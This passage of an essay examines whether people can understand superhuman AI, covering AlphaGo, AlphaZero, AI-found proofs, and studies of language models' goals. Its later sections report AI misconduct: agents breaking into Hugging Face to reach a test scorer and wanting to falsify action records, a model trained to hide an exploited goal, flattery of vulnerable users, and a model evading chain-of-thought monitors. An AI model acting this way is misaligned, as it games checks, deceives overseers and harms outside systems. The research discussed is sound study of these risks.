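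He gives the whole argument about a 30% chance of being right. That may be too high, since six independent steps, each 80% likely, would all be true only about 26% of the time. But even a much lower figure would be reason to doubt that a superintelligence must be indifferent.

Moral insight might not protect us anyway. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible. A machine that knew this and acted on it would rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best arrangement, so the machine would replace us, and by that morality it would be right to do so. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests giving almost the whole accessible universe to pleasure and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves.

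Some people would accept being replaced by something better. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they would welcome minds very different from ours, but that most possible minds would not welcome others in the same way. They expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to fill the galaxies with something that nobody, perhaps not even the machine itself, enjoys.

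We might not be able to tell which of these had happened. If the moral truth were as far beyond us as space travel is beyond Conitzer's ants, a machine that had discovered it would seem to us to have a goal we couldn't understand, and we couldn't check its claim that our deaths were for the best.

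## What people have learned from superhuman game and mathematics systems

Computers now beat everyone at chess and Go, and in 2026 they began to answer mathematical questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. Experts can study the moves and proofs for as long as they like, so these systems directly test whether people can understand something that outperforms them.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Its 37th move in the second game was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players usually made such moves a line lower, because on the fifth line they seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side. One English-language commentator called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake.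 AlphaGo won the game and the match. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, note that people still discuss the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

Professionals later explained the move as a trade, in which AlphaGo gave Lee territory on the side in exchange for influence over the centre. Go players had weighed territory against influence for centuries, so the explanation needed no new concept. AlphaGo had valued a familiar exchange differently. But it is easy to find reasons for a winning move afterwards, and a player who can explain a move's purpose may still be unable to show that it was the best one available.

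### Go players after AlphaGo

If people learned from these programs, their own play should have improved. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the superhuman Go program KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They compared the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move KataGo rated best. The quality of the professionals' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

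Players also began to depart earlier from sequences of moves seen in previous games. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it produces a sequence that no earlier game in their records contains. Before the superhuman programs, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's index of quality. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

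Professionals seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves, though memorising could explain some of their improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also replied better just after an opponent had departed from the program's recommended line, when a memorised sequence would not have helped.

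Memorisation therefore can't explain the whole improvement, but better moves don't prove understanding, because a professional might develop a better feel for the game without being able to say what had changed. Lee said that AlphaGo's moves made him wonder whether the moves he had known were right.

### Teaching grandmasters

In a 2025 study in *PNAS*, Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn particular ideas from AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate.

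AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. Before moving, the program searches many possible continuations and prefers one of them. Schut and colleagues looked for a second list of numbers, v, that gave every position on the preferred line at least as high a score as the matching position on a rejected line:

v · z(preferred, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t) at every step t

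The score is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Among the lists that gave AlphaZero's chosen plans higher scores than the plans it rejected, the researchers picked the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs, which leaves many entries at zero. Such a list is a candidate concept because it picks out something the chosen plans have more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers required the chosen plans to score lower instead.

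Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than one in five of the relevant positions. They trained this version on some examples and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. That removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

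Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, solved puzzles based on these concepts. They next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study gives percentages, from which the numbers of puzzles follow:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
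| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but one of them by only a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's calculations, so the final puzzles may have been easier. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

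In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke one of Black's pawns into advancing, and only then retreated to that square. The advance weakened the position around Black's king. In one line, White could now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained that the advanced pawn gave White a target for an attack. AlphaZero had supplied only the moves, and the grandmaster worked out the reason for them. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four plans for this concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

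This is good evidence that humans can learn some of what AlphaZero knows. It doesn't show how much they can't learn, because the first filter discarded any idea that a weaker program couldn't learn from examples, so grandmasters would never have seen it. We also can't count the discarded candidates as incomprehensible, since many were known ideas or applied to only one position.

### A proof that experts could follow

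In mathematics, checking a result and understanding it are easier to tell apart. A reader can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the last without understanding why anyone would take those steps.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. A suitably scaled square grid does well, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Even a fixed ε this small disproves the conjecture, which implied that ε would have to shrink towards zero as n grew.

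OpenAI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check the proof, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Another of the nine authors, Victor Wang, thought checking went smoothly because the simplified argument took only a few pages. The group also understood the proof well enough to improve it. Will Sawin saw that one prime number was enough where the model had used many.

Erdős's grid corresponds to a simple number system. The model's main step was to use a sequence of larger and larger number systems instead. Jacob Tsimerman had thought of this while briefly looking for a counterexample, but he found it daunting and made no progress. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts, given a reason to look, could have found the construction with about as much effort as they spent studying the model's proof. If she is right, the model's advantage was persistence and wide reading,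 and it had no concepts that the experts lacked.

Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. This avoids a weakness in Yampolskiy's compression argument, because the hints need to contain only what the expert doesn't already know. Gowers thinks the hints for this proof would be fairly short, starting with "look for a counterexample". He doesn't expect that to remain true of AI proofs for long.

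### A formula that nobody could explain at first

The Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, is about polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, we can undo the map within any small enough region. According to the conjecture, we could then undo it everywhere. In July 2026, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard used the model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. With u standing for 1 + xy, it is

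F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so you can't tell from the result alone which point it came from.

Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm the second fact in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the whole example with Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Their entry is dated 20 July, the day after the discovery, and checks in Lean, a similar program, appeared the same day.

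The formula does not show how it was found. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote on his blog What's new that it looked like a massive miracle (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026). *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) counts 360 adjustable numbers in a general map of this kind, but 1,329 separate terms that have to cancel. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, recalls in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example.

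Tao's post, dated 21 July, explains most of the mystery. We can split the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, because any of the three brackets can be the linear factor. Three different pairs of factors therefore have the same product. If we change the product slightly, its roots move only slightly, and we can still tell which root belonged to which factor. This makes multiplication a map that we can undo locally but not globally. The remaining step is to restrict the pairs so that they form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify by calculation that one restriction achieves this, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

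*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) dates a geometric explanation to 23 July and extends it to every higher dimension. By 12 September, van den Essen had written up an elementary route to a counterexample. Checking the counterexample took about a day, finding a good explanation took less than a week, and finding an elementary one took eight weeks. Tao had used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations, and Gao had help from Claude Fable 5, so this record shows what people can understand with help from machines.

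### More proofs than readers

Both results attracted some of the best mathematicians in the world, but most machine-made proofs will not. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, reports that collections such as the Erdős problems database already hold dozens of AI-generated submissions. In many cases no expert has offered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to judge it. Tao also warns that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to slow down or apologise where the argument is hard, so readers know where to concentrate, but in an AI-written proof the routine and difficult steps may read alike.

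On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says mathematicians are still trying to digest them, and argues that trust is moving from human referees to Lean. But Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement it is given, so someone must check that it is the statement people care about. According to *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026), one claimed AI disproof, of the Connes rigidity conjecture, is allegedly invalid because the system used a mathematical object that the conjecture excludes. A formal check would catch such a mistake only if someone had written the exclusion into the statement.

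The famous successes are also a biased sample, since people announce them and keep quiet about failures. Tao describes a more controlled test, First Proof, in which mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions they had never put online. For seven of the problems, expert referees accepted at least one AI solution.

A large number of unread proofs is poor evidence that any of them is beyond human understanding. But for people who need to rely on the results, it may make little difference whether nobody can understand a proof or nobody has had time to try.

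### The legibility problem

Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* argues that science as a whole could come to treat AI systems as chess players treat engines, which they trust because the engines play better than they do, even when the moves make no sense to them. A chess engine works within fixed rules, but a powerful scientific system could replace the concepts we use to describe the world, as germ theory and quantum mechanics did. People took generations to absorb such changes, while AI systems might make them in months and report the results in forms that suit other AI systems. People would then be unable to use the discoveries because they couldn't interpret them. The essay proposes a "translation layer", which would include systems that specialise in explaining discoveries.

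The weakest step in the essay's argument is the claim that people can't use what they can't interpret. The essay mentions metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people take although nobody fully understands how it works. It points out that metformin came from a long series of human experiments, but doctors could test a machine's drug just as surgeons could have tested a machine's advice to boil their instruments. The comparison with chess is also too pessimistic, since the grandmasters understood at least some of AlphaZero's strangest plans once they saw the calculations.

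A more ambitious reply is that the gap may never become very wide. The economics blog Noahpinion discusses François Chollet's conjecture that improving intelligence is like making a ball rounder: beyond some point, further improvement hardly matters. Machines would keep their advantages in speed and memory, but Chollet thinks people can get most of these from external tools. If he is right, superintelligent machines might never be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, and their discoveries could usually be translated into terms people understand. Noahpinion presents this only as a possibility. Even if it is true, it would do little to reduce the backlog, which depends more on how fast machines produce results than on how deep the results are.

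### Goals that people chose

People set the goal in all these cases. AlphaGo and AlphaZero played to win games with human rules, and Erdős posed his problem eighty years before a machine solved it. These cases are therefore evidence about whether we can follow methods better than our own, but they provide little evidence about whether we could understand unfamiliar goals.

Knowing the goal also made the means easier to follow. The grandmaster could see the point of a queen sacrifice because it improved White's chances of winning. The mathematicians could check a proof only because they knew what it was supposed to prove.

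The chess study is a little more relevant to the question about goals, because some of AlphaZero's concepts amount to temporary aims within a game, such as restricting the opponent's pieces. The grandmasters seem to have learned a few of these from examples. People can therefore learn some unfamiliar instrumental goals, at least when they already know the final goal.

Mathematics might eventually provide a better test. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts how Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, imagined an oracle that could settle mathematical statements but could not make definitions. Mathematicians would still have to decide what was worth asking. Gowers guesses that AI will soon also be good at formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. If a system then kept returning to a definition that mathematicians saw no point in, they could try to work out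 what it was for, and success would show that people can discover a purpose they didn't supply.

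## How well the goals of today's AI models are understood

People may already have built systems with goals that nobody gave them. Developers of a language model choose the text and tasks it is trained on and how its answers are scored. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's billions of parameters, a little at a time, to raise the scores. Developers can see that the behaviour has improved, but a model might behave well for any of several reasons that would all earn the same score.

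### Goals that nobody chose

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares training to natural selection. A squirrel that hides nuts is more likely to survive the winter and breed. Hiding them as part of a plan to leave descendants would take a brain that understood how winter, food and mating were connected, and squirrels had to survive winters long before such a brain could evolve. An urge to hide nuts could evolve much more easily. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also tends to find whatever most easily improves the score, even if this gives the model a drive its developers never intended.

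Our taste for sugar has a similar history. Sweet food was usually nourishing for our ancestors, so a liking for sweetness was a good proxy, or stand-in, for a desire to eat well. Then people learned to make sweets, and the liking began to harm them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's proxies to fail in the same way once it is intelligent enough to have options it never had in training.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a problem that would remain even if training produced only careful planners. As with the assistant trained on customers' ratings, the training data may fit the goal of helping people and the goal of winning their approval equally well. They think models have been learning to win approval, and they give flattery as an example. Training often rewarded models for flattering users, and some models went on to flatter people who were at risk of psychosis.

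A footnote about beavers suggests how researchers might identify a proxy. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignore leaks they can see but not hear. Leaks in ordinary dams make noise, so researchers had to build silent ones to learn this. Researchers can use the same method to study a model's goals, but they first have to guess which two things training might have confused, so that they can design a test that separates them.

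This argument is a good reason to expect unknown goals. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and predict that an AI will pursue something that seems pointless and alien to us. But their examples of hoarding nuts, eating sugar and flattering users are all easy to describe, so they don't suggest that an AI would have a goal we lack the concepts to describe.

### Whether training gives what it trains for

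*The Standard Analogy* is a fictional dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir. Simplicia complains that Doomimir keeps talking about evolution when he could look at what training does. She says developers routinely and successfully train networks for very specific tasks. Her favourite example is a network trained to do clock-face arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers examined its internal workings and confirmed that it had learned a method for this kind of addition.

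Doomimir replies that success at arithmetic doesn't show that a model will want what its trainers hoped. He mentions breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop and ended up with bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer. Simplicia accepts the example but thinks a breeder who had considered what she was selecting for could have predicted the bullies. She adds that evolution gives no guidance beyond which genes spread, while developers can show a model billions of examples of what they want, which she thinks leaves much less room for odd solutions.

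Her other argument concerns the order of training. A model first learns to predict human writing, and only then do developers use reinforcement learning to reward the answers they like. They often subtract a penalty for straying from the original model:

score = reward − β × average of ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and original models give to an answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the new model always gives an answer that the original gave half the time, the logarithm is about 0.7. If it always gives an answer that the original gave one time in a million, the logarithm is about 14, so the extra reward must be about 20 times as large to outweigh the penalty. The penalty discourages bizarre answers, but a model with a bizarre goal could still give ordinary ones.

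Doomimir says models seem helpful because their trainers selected them for seeming helpful. He is right that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good goals, but it isn't evidence of bad ones either. He is pessimistic because a goal humans could survive might need to be right in 100 independent yes-or-no respects. Only about one goal in 10³⁰ would then qualify, and training models to act more like people might settle just a few of the hundred. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the figure of 100, which he only supposes. Simplicia suspects that humans could survive a much larger share of possible goals, and neither of them can measure that share.

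He also predicts that language models will turn out to care about three things he can only call "untranslatable". The best reason to doubt this is that models take many of their concepts from human writing, and people could describe a proxy built from those concepts. But Simplicia's confidence depends on reinforcement learning being a small adjustment at the end of training. She says it would be more dangerous if a model's main abilities came from reinforcement learning. Companies now use far more of it than they did when the dialogue appeared.

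Flattery gives some support to both sides. The pessimists expected AI models to develop drives that developers did not choose, and flattery is one. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that theory had predicted it for decades, and if so, at least one such drive was fairly predictable.

### Searching for a planted goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether investigators could discover a goal deliberately hidden in a model. They first trained the model on invented documents claiming that the automated raters used in training had 52 odd biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model began to exploit the rest as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it predicted the raters would score highly, not just a list of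 habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data all found the goal. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

One tool that helped was the sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into many features. Many respond to a recognisable subject, such as a programming language or, in this case, flaws in automated raters. Investigators can therefore get some of the labels they would need to tell whether a poker player like Armstrong and Mindermann's Alice is trying to win or lose. The labels are approximate, because a person or another model has to guess what each feature represents from the examples that activate it.

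The audit shows that people can find a hidden goal even when the model doesn't reveal it, and how much they may depend on access that most outsiders don't have. But Marks and colleagues had planted the goal using documents in plain English, so people were certain to be able to understand it, and the training data contained many clues. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

### Asking models what they prefer

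Researchers can also look for goals that nobody planted. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They made 23 language models choose between pairs of these outcomes, and presented each pair in both orders in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

From these choices they estimated a score μ for each outcome, and a variance σ² that measures how much the score fluctuates. The probability that a model picks x over y is then

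P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the bell curve's running total. If both variances are a half, equal scores give a 50% chance of picking x, a lead of one point gives 84%, and a lead of two points gives 98%.

A model with no real preferences should often contradict itself. It might choose a parrot over a bicycle, a bicycle over a piano, and a piano over a parrot. Random answers about three outcomes would form a circle like this a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circles. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate a model's scores for outcomes from activity inside it. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with their highest score more than 60% of the time.

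A rate below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers, is good evidence that the models' answers are consistent. The scores also predicted choices that the researchers had held back. In that respect, this resembles the test in which a person ranks possible futures as a machine would, except that a statistical model takes the person's place.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and they suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. Larger models also disliked futures in which their preferences had reversed. Bostrom would expect this of an agent that wants to keep its goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models resist being changed.

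Their most widely repeated result concerns the value of lives. They fitted a curve to the score for saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

By this method's estimate, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but even a weak preference can produce such a ratio. If a is 0.1 for both countries and b is 0.23 higher for Japan, ten American lives score the same as one Japanese life, because 0.1 × ln 10 is about 0.23. With the same variances as before, the model would then pick one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time.

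*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally, whatever the nationality, when it answered on a five-point scale with a neutral middle. When the scale had four points and no middle, its answers produced a ranking of countries. That ranking may reflect some preference, since a truly indifferent model would pick each option about half the time. But the preference might not affect how the model treats people when it isn't forced to choose.

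Researchers can't easily avoid forced-choice questions when they study a model's priorities. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that we can't tell whether a model puts honesty above helpfulness unless it has to sacrifice one of them, but that answers to these questions depend heavily on the wording and often fail to predict answers in other settings.

A more direct test is whether a model will work harder for what it says it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first fitted 28 sets of preference scores, each of which predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. The models then did the same task twice. They were told that success would bring about an outcome from the top third of their ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Judges who didn't know which version was which compared the results for 8,400 pairs of prompts. The study reports a gap between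 the fitted preferences and behaviour. This might be because the models did their best every time or didn't believe the promises. Even so, the gap is a reason to be careful about calling these preferences goals, since a goal is something an agent acts to bring about.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

Investigators have given different accounts of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the security test they were taking. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave more weight to the agents' interest in the test's scorer, which could also explain the break-in.

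The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They used AI to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several reasons, and these were among the most common:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
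| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. Some agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

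The agents' motives make little sense unless we know that many of them falsely believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers, as well as whether the answers were right. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had set up no such check. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, but within hours they had another way to produce the right answers. An investigator who knew only that they wanted to pass would have expected them to hand in those answers and stop. The apes watching a man search the wrong haystack faced a simpler version of the same problem.

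We can be fairly confident that the scorer mattered to the agents, because they also spent days on other projects to find out how it worked. The split between 60% and 30% is much less certain. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they had no time to check its labels in detail. They also couldn't question the internal model behind nearly all the other agents.

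Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a LessWrong post about the report, stressed these limits. One pointed out that using a model to investigate other models would fail badly if they were colluding. Another objected that OpenAI could remove material from the report before publication, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

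Learning how a scorer works is an instrumental goal, and the report doesn't establish what final goal it served. The agents might have wanted to pass their own tests, to help as many agents as possible to pass, or to do something else that training had rewarded along with both. Passing is the most obvious goal, but some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help others, and they described this in their reasoning as helping their peers. An OpenAI researcher also mentioned that training had sometimes taught agents to collaborate. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so the investigators were in roughly the position of an ape that knows what the experimenter is looking for but not why.

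### Reading a model's reasoning

METR could say as much as it did about the agents' goals because they reasoned in something close to English. There is also some reason to think that this reasoning was candid. Many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions to fool the scorer, but they seemed uninterested in disguising their thoughts. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the models have had little reason to learn to make their reasoning look good.

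This source of evidence may be getting worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating, and in some tests it evaded OpenAI's monitors. Most of these findings came from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring, so they are stronger evidence of its abilities than of its usual behavior.

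OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, a model that revealed less there would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

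OpenAI's Astra model does some of its reasoning outside natural language, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues complained that the original news report had caused undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the new design. But Pachocki had helped write a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

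A model could reason without words and still use only concepts that people have. A carpenter who judges by eye whether a shelf will fit is thinking about a shelf, even if she says nothing to herself. But researchers would have to work out what such a model was thinking about from its internal activity, which is much harder than reading a transcript.

### Whether these methods will work on more capable systems

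The goals in these cases were unknown or hidden. Marks and colleagues hid one on purpose, while nobody chose flattery or the Hugging Face agents' interest in the scorer. GPT-4o's ranking of lives, if it is a goal, may be closer to a strange one, though people have held worse views about foreigners. Nobody has found a goal beyond our concepts in a present model, but these methods would be unlikely to find one. The auditors looked for a goal that had come from English documents, the surveys offered outcomes that people had described, and METR relied on reasoning that people could mostly read. Present models' training on human writing is a better reason to doubt that they have such goals, but it would be a weaker reason for a system that had learned mainly from its own experience.

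A goal that looks harmless today might also lead to different behavior when a system has more options. As Doomimir points out, someone observing our distant ancestors might have thought they were good at spreading their genes. Simplicia replies that careful observers could have predicted that people with advanced technology would care about sex, sugar and fun. She may be right, but predicting the invention of calorie-free sweeteners would have been much harder. Even if we correctly identified a model's drives, we might not foresee what a far more capable system would do to satisfy them.

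Investigations are also becoming harder to do without AI. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing to study roughly a week of activity, and people could read only a small part of the material. Relying on AI to read the rest raises Davidson's question about the Saturnian translator. People can check a sample of the AI's work, as METR tried to do, but these checks become less reliable as the material gets harder to follow.

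Developers will still have access to the system's internal workings, which made a great difference in the 2025 audit. Better tools might let them find goals that no present method could. But Marks and colleagues knew what goal they had planted, so they could tell the teams whether their answers were right. If a goal arose by accident, investigators could test their answer only by using it to predict what the system would do in new situations, and a system that knew about the test could behave as they expected.
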